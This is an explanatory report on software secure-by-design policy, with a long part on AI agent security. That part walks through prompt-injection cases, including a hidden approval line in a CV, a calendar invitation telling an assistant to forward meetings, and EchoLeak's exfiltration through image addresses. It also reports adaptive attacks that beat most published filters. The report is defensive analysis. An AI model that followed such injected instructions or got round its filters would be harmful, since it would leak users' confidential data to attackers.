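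CISA includes this goal in its broader meaning, and has good evidence that old errors keep coming back. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used belong to "stubborn" types, which have appeared on an annual list of the 25 worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, found that the 2024 list of the worst weaknesses included ten of the 13 defects that the nonprofit research organisation MITRE had listed as "unforgivable" in 2007.

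The calendar assistant shows how far apart the meanings are.

| Meaning | Who uses it | What the assistant's vendor would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design principles | Saltzer and Schroeder; security architects | Let the assistant open only meetings it was invited to | A programming error exposes those meetings |
| Responsibility for customers' security | CISA and its partners | Include access logs in the basic price, and revoke tokens itself after a theft | The assistant can still read every mailbox |
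| Documented process | NIST, CIS, SAFECode | List likely attacks, review the code and keep the records | The records describe careful work on a poor design |
| Removal of a class of flaw | CISA; Google's Android team | Tie each token to a secret key on the vendor's server, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere | An attacker who controls the server can still use the tokens |

### The pledge of 2024

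CISA tried to turn secure by design into company commitments through its *Secure by Design Pledge*. On 8 May 2024, 68 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, signed the pledge, promising a good-faith effort towards seven goals over the following year. It covers business software, including cloud services, but not physical devices or consumer products.

| Goal | An example of what a signer could do |
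|---|---|
| More use of multifactor authentication | Switch it on for every user by default |
| Fewer default passwords shared by every copy of a product | Give each copy its own random password |
| Fewer flaws of one or more whole classes, which the signer picks | Write new products in languages that prevent memory errors |
| More customers installing security patches | Install updates automatically |
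| A public policy for reporting flaws | Allow outsiders to test products, and promise not to sue those who do so in good faith |
| Timely and accurate public records of flaws | Record every critical flaw that customers must patch, with its cause |
| Better evidence of break-ins for customers | Keep logs for six months at no extra charge |

These are sensible goals, and free logs would have helped Microsoft's customers in 2023. But none of the seven goals limits how much a product may access. The vendor of the calendar assistant could make progress on all of them and still hold a permanent token for every mailbox in a customer's company.

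The pledge is voluntary and not legally binding. Signers decide how to meet each goal and how to show it, and CISA does not enforce the pledge or check whether signers keep it. CISA accepts some plans as progress, such as a published roadmap for removing a class of flaw. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back.

The softer version attracted 248 signers within about six months, and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies in September 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the figure at "some 300" that April, which was probably a generous rounding.

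Some AI vendors signed the pledge, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Scale AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesloft were not on the September 2025 list of signatories. Buyers can't use the pledge to hold those three to anything, though their absence is not evidence of poor security.

### What the signers reported

Critics of the pledge said from the start that signing it did not guarantee action. In October 2024, shortly before the six-month mark, Jack Cable, who helped to lead the programme at CISA, told The Record that there had been "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports of measurable progress (*CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). That was about 6% of the signers, although they all still had at least half a year to report. Cable said the results had exceeded expectations.

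In June 2025, a month after the first 68 companies reached their deadline, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page linked to reports from only ten companies. The page left out Tenable, Trend Micro and Vanta, which Bugcrowd, a signer that sells services for reporting flaws, praised for sharing their progress. Even with these three, the total would be only about 5% of the signers. Bugcrowd also complained of a "troubling accountability gap" because many signers had shown the public nothing after six months.

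Some of the reported changes were substantial. Snowflake, which stores data for other companies, announced that it would stop accepting logins with a password alone by November 2025. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates. It is much harder to tell whether the pledge caused such changes. Microsoft had begun its Secure Future Initiative six months before it signed the pledge. Even Cable claimed only that the pledge let companies make small improvements faster than before.

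He also responded to calls for CISA to remove signers that did nothing. He said CISA would keep them on the list, and customers would notice that they had published no report. But CISA's collection of reports was incomplete, so a customer couldn't tell a company that had done nothing from one whose report CISA had missed.

### The programme in late 2026

The programme's three leaders have left. Cable departed at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their resignations in April 2025. CISA's acting director at the time said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". Some observers predicted that CISA would keep the programme but deprive it of resources.

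CISA still promotes the idea. In December 2025, its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) called work on those weaknesses "integral" to the initiative. In July 2026, a senior CISA official said that new guidance on handling reports of flaws also supported the initiative, according to Jamison's *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026). The next month, CISA released the review of exploited flaws that Help Net Security covered. The agency's announcement, included in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, advised organisations to adopt secure by design principles.

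The pledge has developed less. In 2024 Cable said CISA planned to add requirements in the second year, including the removal of certain bad practices, and to find an independent organisation to judge progress. In January 2026 CISA was still inviting companies on its pledge page to sign up to the original seven goals, and still said it did not verify whether signers kept their commitments.

CISA's new strategy, published on 26 October 2026, promises guidance on software security but focuses mainly on defending critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. So secure by design remains at CISA mainly as advice. Two weeks after the strategy came out, Lord and Zabierek launched their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

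### A label without a pass mark

Any vendor can call its product secure by design because there is no agreed test for the claim. Defenders of the term can point to ways of measuring it. In 2023, CISA wanted manufacturers to publish their analysis of likely threats, attest that they followed NIST's framework, and report statistics such as defect rates, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2023). CIS and SAFECode also emphasise measurable evidence.

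These measures help a buyer compare vendors or follow one vendor over time, but they don't define how much security is enough. A vendor whose defects fall by 2% a year can report steady progress for decades. With a fixed standard, however, companies may do just enough to meet it. ISMS.online's *Why Vendors May Struggle to Maintain "Secure by Design" Momentum* quotes John Allison of the code-security company Checkmarx as saying that vendors rushing to market often do only enough security work to pass a certification.

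The critics are right about the label as a whole, but a vendor can make narrower claims that someone could prove false. For example, a single counterexample would disprove "Since March, every query to our customer database has been parameterised", whereas no one could disprove "We take a secure by design approach". A vendor that names the flaw, the products covered and the date tells a buyer much more than one that has only signed the pledge.

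### Mistakes in coding and operation

A good design doesn't prevent every failure, because programmers make mistakes when they implement it and staff make mistakes when they run the system. In May 2026, for example, CISA learned from a reporter that keys to its own government cloud accounts were in a public code repository. A security researcher had found them, but nobody answered his company's nine warning emails. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), CISA had no plan for this kind of incident, so its staff had to write one during the response. Replacing the keys took longer than they expected.

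Defenders of secure by design would say that design determines how much harm such mistakes do. If the keys had expired an hour after CISA issued them, they would probably have been useless by the time anyone found them. But the design also has to cover how a system is operated, as Microsoft's seven-year-old signing key showed.

The objection is therefore strongest when secure by design means only good principles or careful work before release. CISA's meaning also covers patches and logs after the sale. It still can't cover everything, because some customers keep using products that no longer get patches, which CISA named in its review as a significant cause of break-ins. The maker can reduce this problem by saying at the time of sale how long it will supply patches, but it can't make the customer upgrade.

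### The cost to small makers

Easterly, who had worked on software security in the army and at Morgan Stanley, wrote that the work was "never easy, cheap, or perfect" even with significant resources. Small vendors have fewer resources. If a secure login system costs $300,000 to build regardless of the number of customers, a vendor with 3,000 customers spends $100 on each, while one with 30 spends $10,000.

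The usual reply is that early security work saves money on later repairs. Maria Opre, an analyst quoted by ISMS.online, called it "a wise investment", but she gave no figures. The saving may also come too late for a company that has to win its first customers this year.

Small vendors can often avoid the largest costs. They can rent a login system instead of building one, and free tools support parameterised queries. A new company also has no old code to rewrite, whereas replacing a large C or C++ program can take years. Documenting processes is probably the worst burden, since a company with five engineers may need many of the same records as one with 500. A regulator or buyer worried about small vendors could ask for fewer documents and insist on a few inexpensive protections.

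Many small companies signed CISA's pledge. Unfortunately, this says little about their costs, because signing is almost free.

### Responsibility without liability

CISA tells makers to take ownership of their customers' security, but a maker that signs the pledge and fails its customers owes them nothing extra. The vendor in the earlier dollar example would still launch early, because promising to "own" its customers' losses costs it nothing unless they can collect. Help Net Security noted that CISA's 2026 review did not explain why years of voluntary pledges had fallen short, or answer vendors who resist a phrase that hints at legal liability.

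CISA says buyers can supply the pressure, and encourages them to make security a condition of their contracts and to ask which classes of flaw a vendor has removed. Patrick Tiquet of the password-management company Keeper Security told ISMS.online that if customers insist on the pledge and check that vendors keep it, it will become "a basic expectation". This could work for JPMorganChase, but a small business has much less power over its suppliers, and CISA acknowledges that consumers and small businesses still carry too much of the burden.

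Easterly compared secure by design to the movement for safer cars that followed Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The comparison is good, but it weakens the case for a voluntary pledge, because Congress passed a vehicle safety law the year after the book came out and federal rules soon required seat belts in new cars. Software makers have opposed even gentler measures. In March 2025 the software trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", although it did not mention secure by design. Some binding rules for software now exist, and a later section covers them.

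### Android and Rust

The best evidence that secure by design can work comes from Google's work to remove memory-safety flaws from Android. These flaws let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. For example, a program might set aside space for 100 characters and then store 200, overwriting whatever was next to that space. An attacker who chooses the extra characters may be able to take over the program.

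The programming languages C and C++, long used for the lower layers of operating systems, allow this error. Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, prevents it in almost all code. Its compiler rejects many dangerous programs before they can run, and a program that tries to write past the end of its space stops instead. Programmers can lift some of these restrictions in sections marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

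*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws made up more than 70% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android from 2019 to 2021, which was about normal for the industry. In 2025 they fell below 20% for the first time. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink simply because other flaws became more common.

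Google achieved this mainly by changing how it wrote new code, and plenty of C and C++ remains in Android. That weakens the argument that removing memory flaws requires a huge rewrite. Rust was not the only cause, since Google also used other protections and wrote new code in other safe languages, such as Java and Kotlin.

Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. Google called this a reduction of more than 1,000 times, and dividing the two figures gives about 5,000.

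An estimate based on a single flaw is obviously uncertain. Suppose the true rate was five times higher, at one flaw per million lines. Google would then have expected to find about five, and the chance of finding no more than one would have been

P(0 or 1) = e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5) ≈ 4%.

So chance is unlikely to explain much of the difference, even with such a small count, and a rate of one flaw per million lines would still be 1,000 times lower than for C and C++. A more serious problem is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But if they eventually find 100 flaws instead of one, the density will be 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than for C and C++.

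The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a program that handles image files. Google found it before any public release, and another protection in Android would have stopped attackers from using it. The flaw was in unsafe code, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines. If those lines were as dangerous as C or C++, Google might have expected about 200 flaws in them. Rust confines most of the danger to a small part of the code, which reviewers can check with extra care, but it doesn't make the error impossible.

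### Security and speed

Security and launches often compete, as Opet's demand assumes, but Google found that its engineers also worked faster in Rust. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google also had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Engineers usually lose much more time to a change that is undone than they spent making it, because they have to find the fault, repair it and go through review again.

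Google did not assign tasks to languages at random. Engineers may have picked Rust for new, self-contained components, which are easier to work on than old C++ programs. The first people to learn Rust may also have been unusually good engineers. Google tried to make the comparison fair by counting only its own Android developers, many of whom wrote in both languages, and by following the results over several years. The advantage in revisions has lasted since 2023, so the enthusiasm of a few early users probably does not fully explain it.

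Even if the figures are accurate, they measure the speed of individual changes, not how soon a product launches. Google spent years training engineers and making Rust work with the rest of Android. Vander Stoep suspected that reviews became much faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience. A vendor that switched languages two months before a launch would probably miss the date. Google's results suggest that some security work speeds up later launches, as long as managers accept the extra work well before a launch date is at stake.

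A release gate comes at the end of a project, when removing a class of flaw is most expensive. A vendor that relies only on gates will keep facing conflicts between security and launches. It would do better to require safe tools when a project starts and use the gate to check that the team used them.

### How far the Android result extends

Eliminating the remaining memory-safety flaws in Android would now remove less than a fifth of its vulnerabilities. Memory errors played no part in Opet's calendar example or in the theft of the Drift tokens. Many AI applications use languages such as Python, which already prevent most of these errors, so an AI vendor would benefit from Rust mainly in lower-level software, such as the programs that open uploaded images. The figures also come from one very large company, which reported them itself.

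Other classes of flaw can be solved the same way if a tool can recognise the error. A tool can spot a database query that isn't parameterised, and a product can be built not to start until the customer replaces the default password. Broken access control, which CISA's review also lists among the errors attackers use most, is harder to prevent this way because a compiler can't determine which employees should see a customer's files. Someone has to decide that and write it down correctly.

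Prompt injection is harder still. As in SQL injection, an attacker puts a command where the system expects ordinary data. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text, and nobody has found a reliable way to make the model itself keep them separate.

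## Designing AI products that stay secure when the model is fooled

Nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely, so a vendor cannot make an AI agent safe from it by delaying the launch. The vendor can, however, limit what the agent is able to do when an attack succeeds. A hostile email that fools an assistant does little harm if the assistant can read only one calendar and needs its user's approval to send anything. Such limits usually mean fewer features, so vendors have to weigh security against what the product can do as well as when it launches.

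### Why databases got a fix and language models haven't

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that it is a dangerous mistake for security staff to treat prompt injection and SQL injection as the same attack. The NCSC published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and data differently, but a language model handles all text alike and only predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him. Nothing built into the model gives this line less authority than the recruiter's request.

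Developers can label outside text as data and train the model not to follow instructions in it. StruQ, a defence modelled on parameterised queries, does this. But the separation is learned behaviour, so an attacker can look for text that makes the model follow the instructions anyway. Attacks that researchers tailored to StruQ succeeded in every case they tried.

David C concluded that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its powers for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

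This judgment applies to today's models. A different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart, but vendors shouldn't plan on it. Even SQL injection, which has a complete fix, peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described it, because so few websites had protected themselves.

### Filters and persistent attackers

Many vendors put a filter in front of the model to catch injected instructions. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks, and each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds is

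1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

An attacker could make 500 tries by sending one email to each employee of a medium-sized company, and would have an even chance of at least one success after 69. To keep the chance of any success in 500 tries below 1%, the filter would have to miss no more than about one attack in 50,000.

Real attempts aren't independent. If the 500 emails are nearly identical, a filter that stops one will probably stop them all. But an attacker who learns which emails failed can change the next one, which worsens the defender's odds.

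The best evidence on such attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences' developers had mostly tested them with fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

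Two of the defences relied on careful wording of the instructions to the model. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a specially trained model, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Combining filters didn't solve the problem either. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who between them succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

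These rates probably overstate what a casual criminal would achieve. The researchers used a lot of computing power, and in the filter tests their program could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't. But the fixed lists understate the danger by much more. A vendor that advertises a 1% failure rate should say whether the attackers in its test knew what defence they were facing.

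Filters are still worth having. They stop unsophisticated attacks with little effort, and David C pointed out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a vendor that logs the failures may get an early warning. However, all 12 defences tried either to make the model resist an attack or to detect one, and none reduced the agent's permissions.

### Limiting the damage

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent built on a large language model (LLM) has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Vendors can get closer to this with several measures, most of them older than AI.

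David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company isn't allowed to search its files, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be allowed to either. The rule is hard to follow because people buy email assistants largely to combine strangers' messages with their own files.

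Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a copied token, though they don't stop a model from being fooled. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends access that expires when the job is finished and checking an agent's permission at every request. In one of its invented examples, a customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts up. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach customers' accounts.

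**Blocked outbound channels.** An agent that has read something secret can leak it by sending an email, opening a web address that contains the secret, or showing an image from an attacker's server. The vendor can block all such routes except the few the product needs. Allowing every address inside the customer's company isn't safe enough. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an attacker gets an assistant to write to the user's coworker and ask them to approve something dangerous.

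**Confirmation.** A person approves any step that is hard to reverse, such as a payment or a deletion. People who see 50 requests a day soon approve them without reading, so the vendor should save confirmation for the few steps that matter. Even a careful user can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters, and a long message is much harder to check on a smartwatch that reads it aloud. The Australian Signals Directorate says designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which steps need approval.

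**Separation of reading and acting.** This measure is the most specific to AI. The part of the system that reads untrusted text should be separate from the part that can act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, most of which apply this idea in some form.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little through the results, since the model doesn't read them |
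| Plan, then execute | The model chooses all its actions before it reads any outside text | Change what an action contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, which has no tools, reads the outside text | Distort the text that the second model produces |
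| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, and ordinary software runs it on the outside text | Change what an action contains |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply through documents the system has fetched |

Suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. With "plan, then execute", the assistant first commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss. Hidden instructions in a calendar entry can't add another recipient, though they can still change what the email says.

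### Tracking where text came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system built on the "code, then execute" pattern. Microsoft researchers built a similar system called FIDES, which also tracks the origin of every piece of data and uses ordinary software to check each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how FIDES works and measures the trade-offs of its protection.

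FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read an email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a report, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If the email came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

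Suppose a user asks the agent to check her last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to her calendar.

1. The planning model calls the tool that reads email. Because outsiders may have written the messages, FIDES stores their text and gives the planning model only a placeholder, like a numbered ticket for a coat.
2. The planning model passes the placeholder to a second model, which has no tools, and asks whether the emails contain a meeting request. The second model can answer only yes or no.
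3. The planning model reads the answer. This is the only thing it learns from the outsiders' text.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model copies the date, time and participants into a fixed form. FIDES stores the form behind another placeholder.
5. The planning model asks to create the event with the contents of that placeholder. Ordinary software compares the labels with the vendor's rules, then allows or refuses the action.

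A typical rule allows an important action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only to people who already have permission to read it.

A hostile email can still make the second model answer wrongly or put the meeting on the wrong day. But its text never reaches the planning model, and its wording can't affect the final check because that check doesn't use a language model. If the labels and rules are right, sending more emails doesn't make a forbidden action more likely.

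Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The task-completion figures below are simple averages across the four settings without attacks. The researchers left out attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
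|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with the rules switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with the rules on | 0 | 50% |

The rules stopped every attack, and the placeholders recovered some of the usefulness lost to them. But the protected agent still completed only about 60% as many tasks as the ordinary agent. This loss should shrink as models improve. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger OpenAI model, up from 41%. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably lose fewer tasks to the protections.

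A better model can't recover all of the lost tasks, because FIDES blocked some of them by design. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants the agent to do with a different file. A vendor that wants to offer this feature has to accept the risk or ask the user to approve each payment.

The guarantee also has gaps. FIDES controls direct data flows, but someone watching which tools the agent uses, and in what order, might still work out part of a secret. It also assumes that the descriptions of the agent's tools are trustworthy, which is doubtful when customers install tools written by strangers. FIDES can also permit a bad action. In one banking test, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent picked a transaction because the amount was large, without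 reading the description, and changed the password. FIDES allowed this because no untrusted text had affected the decision.

The benchmark was easier than real use in one respect. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A vendor doesn't know the attacks in advance and must guess where attackers will hide instructions, and one wrong guess leaves a way in. The tested version also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers in step 2, because few of the tasks needed it, so the results provide little evidence of how well that restriction works.

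### The calendar assistant, redesigned

Opet worried about thieves stealing the calendar assistant's token. If the assistant uses a language model, an outsider could also send an invitation containing hidden instructions. The vendor needs to protect against both attacks.

It should begin with permissions, because data the assistant can't reach is safe from both attacks. To find a free hour, the assistant needs people's busy times but not their email. The vendor could request access to the user's full calendar but only to the busy times of her colleagues. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a very similar example of excessive permission, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings.

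Next, the vendor replaces the company-wide token with a separate one for each employee, which expires after an hour and works only from the vendor's server. Suppose the vendor has 700 customers with 1,000 employees each. A thief who stole the old tokens could read 700,000 mailboxes. If 4% of the employees use the assistant in a given hour, a thief who copied every valid new token would have tokens for 28,000 calendars and couldn't use them from another computer. An intruder who stayed on the vendor's server could still collect new tokens, so the vendor also has to detect the break-in.

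The vendor splits the calendar assistant into two models, as in FIDES. One model has no tools, and it reads invitations and fills in a form with the date, start time, length and organiser. The other handles the employee's request and never sees an invitation's text. Ordinary software limits it to adding or moving entries in the employee's own calendar. If the employee wants to invite someone, the assistant shows her the full address and exact text and waits for her to click to approve. The server can connect only to the calendar service, and the app doesn't load images or links from invitations.

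Suppose a stranger sends an invitation with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward next week's meetings to him. The reading model may be fooled, but it has no way to send anything and the form has no space for a list of meetings. The worst it can do is enter the wrong time or organiser. The planning model never receives the line. The stranger can still attempt ordinary fraud by putting a fake meeting in front of the employee, perhaps with a title urging her to phone a number, and she may believe it.

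The new version can no longer summarise the emails that led up to a meeting or carry out a request such as "do whatever Priya's invitation asks", so the vendor will probably lose some sales to a competitor that offers both. Under the launch gate suggested in an earlier section, a vendor would refuse to launch any agent that a single hostile email could cause to send out a customer's files. The redesigned assistant could pass that gate on its launch date even though its model can still be fooled.

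### Three failures and their design causes

In real products, a fooled model has been only one of several causes of failure.

Thieves who had Drift's tokens in August 2025 could export large volumes of sales and support records without tricking the chat agent. A chat agent on a website has little need to export a customer's records in bulk. Narrower permissions and tokens that worked only from Salesloft's own servers would have reduced the damage without any change to the AI.

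EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security described in June 2025, did involve fooling a model. Copilot answers questions using a company's own emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it might read the email alongside confidential material and place some of that material in the web address of an image. Loading the image would send the material to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

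Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, and Aim's researchers got past it. The deeper cause was that one model could read emails from strangers and private files in the same session, and its answers could reach outside servers. JPMorganChase warns about this combination in its advice on agents. A strict block on outside images would have closed this route even if the model was completely fooled.

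The latest case concerns software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to other programs. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and an independent foundation now looks after it. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in such software. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the others had still not been fixed in late November.

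Amazon Web Services confirmed one of the flaws, which let the researchers bypass certain identity checks and perform unauthorised operations in a test account. Three others could expose source code and login details, depending on how a company had set up the tool. The firm's co-founder, Noa Hen, said the flaws came mainly from how developers had used MCP, not from the protocol itself.

Most of this rests on the account of the firm itself, whose business is finding flaws and which benefits from alarming headlines. Amazon's confirmation supports only one of the findings. Still, the flaws Matthews describes are familiar, such as missing identity checks, and software developers knew how to prevent them long before MCP existed. Hen blamed how quickly companies had adopted the technology. These flaws fit Opet's complaint about rushed features better than EchoLeak does, because careful work before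 launch could have prevented many of them.

The MCP flaws also weaken the protection a system like FIDES can give. If a tool doesn't check who is calling it, an attacker can call it directly and bypass the agent and all its rules.

### What official guidance asks of AI makers

Official sources now largely agree that the model will sometimes be fooled. David C's article and the joint guidance of May 2026 both recommend limits that don't depend on the model's judgment, and both treat AI security as part of ordinary security. The two differ in how firmly they rank the measures.

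| Question | David C, for the NCSC | Joint guidance, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a vendor stop prompt injection? | Probably never completely | Strong controls on input can partly reduce it |
| What matters most? | Limits on the system's actions that don't rely on a language model | Many layers of protection, with strict limits on access |
| What about filters? | Be wary of lists of forbidden phrases, and of products that claim to stop the attack | Recommended, as one layer |
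| When should a company avoid an agent? | When it can't tolerate the remaining risk | For anything except low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

The joint guidance is more useful as a checklist. It divides its advice among developers, vendors and the organisations that run agents. It recommends that developers give every agent its own identity, separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, and stop agents from changing their own privileges. It advises whoever deploys an agent to prevent it from editing the logs of its own actions. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

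But the checklist is very long and doesn't set priorities for a small vendor. Some of its items are also much weaker than others. It recommends a second agent to check tasks against policy, and approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. If the checkers are language models reading the same hostile text, one attack may fool them all, as happened with the combined filters in tests by Nasr and colleagues. The guidance also calls for a person's approval when the stakes are high. A vendor with little money should start with limits on permissions and outbound connections, which ordinary software can enforce.

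The advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is the strictest part of the guidance and the hardest to reconcile with what vendors sell. Opet's original calendar assistant, with its access to a whole company's email, would clearly fail. The redesigned one might pass if the customer considered its employees' meetings harmless enough, but the guidance doesn't specify what counts as low-risk or non-sensitive, and a law firm's calendar can reveal who its clients are. The document also doesn't oblige vendors to follow it. CISA, which co-wrote it, says that makers should take responsibility for their customers' security, but the guidance leaves much of the work of limiting an agent's privileges to vendors and operators together, so each can easily assume the other has done it.

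## Producing evidence that security controls are working

Ordinary software can limit what a tricked agent does, but somebody may switch that software off by mistake or launch a new product without connecting it, and customers wouldn't notice until an attack succeeded. Opet asked for continuous evidence that controls are working so that such faults are found sooner. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, treats checking controls as separate work from building them and compares the checking to quality assurance in a factory.

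### Four claims about one control

A vendor that says a control is "in place" may be making any of four claims. One such control is the rule that the redesigned calendar assistant's servers may connect only to the calendar service.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | A written policy and the code that blocks other connections | Nobody has switched the block on |
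| It is switched on | The current settings of a server | Another server, added last week, has no block |
| It runs on everything it should | A full list of servers, compared with the servers that have the block | The block ignores some kinds of traffic |
| It has its effect | A harmless attempt to send data out from each server, which fails | An attacker knows a route that the test didn't try |

The easiest thing to prove about a security control is that it exists, and much of what AI companies publish goes little further. In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it planned for its more capable models, including fake model weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder opened them. It said many of the measures were already in place but didn't say which, so a reader couldn't tell whether the fake weights existed or whether anyone had tested the alarm.

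Other figures support only one claim about a control. Microsoft's 99.97% for phishing-resistant sign-in measures coverage, the share of what a control should protect that it did protect. Nasr and colleagues tested how well 12 defences against prompt injection worked by attacking them. Because the defence was running in every test, their results don't show how much of a vendor's real traffic passes through one.

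### Building the record

The vendor should first state a claim that evidence could disprove. "We restrict outbound traffic" is too vague to disprove. A better claim is "Since 1 March, no server running the calendar assistant has been able to connect to any address except the calendar service." It includes the systems and the start date, and a successful connection from one of those servers to any other address since then would disprove it.

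The next step is to write a test that fails if the control breaks. It is better to try a forbidden connection and see whether the server refuses it than to read the server's settings, because a setting can still be "on" after an update has stopped it from doing anything. The test should also try a permitted connection, which has to succeed, because a server that had lost its network connection would pass the first check. Before relying on the test, the engineers should switch the control off on a spare server and confirm that the test reports a failure.

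The vendor then measures coverage against an inventory that doesn't come from the control itself. A blocking program can list only the servers it runs on, so its own log always shows 100% coverage. The cloud provider's list of the machines it bills for is a good independent inventory, because the provider has a financial reason to keep it complete. Grzelak and colleagues advise companies to start with a central inventory of their data, models, controls and systems.

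When a vendor reports a large number without an inventory of what it covers, outsiders ask for those details. After Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs for break-ins, Rep. Casar's office asked which period, models and kinds of test the figure covered.

A control that has to recognise something, such as a filter for dangerous requests, also needs to be tested with planted inputs. Makers of antivirus software have long agreed on a harmless file that all their products should detect, so customers can check that a scanner is running without handling a real virus. An AI vendor can do the same with a harmless phrase that its filter always flags. Sending the phrase tests whether traffic reaches the filter and whether the alarm reaches a person. It does not measure how well the filter recognises real attacks, which needs separate tests with realistic material.

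The vendor should plant at least one input in every stream of traffic. If it scattered 50 inputs at random, it would have about an 8% chance of missing a stream that carried 5% of the traffic.

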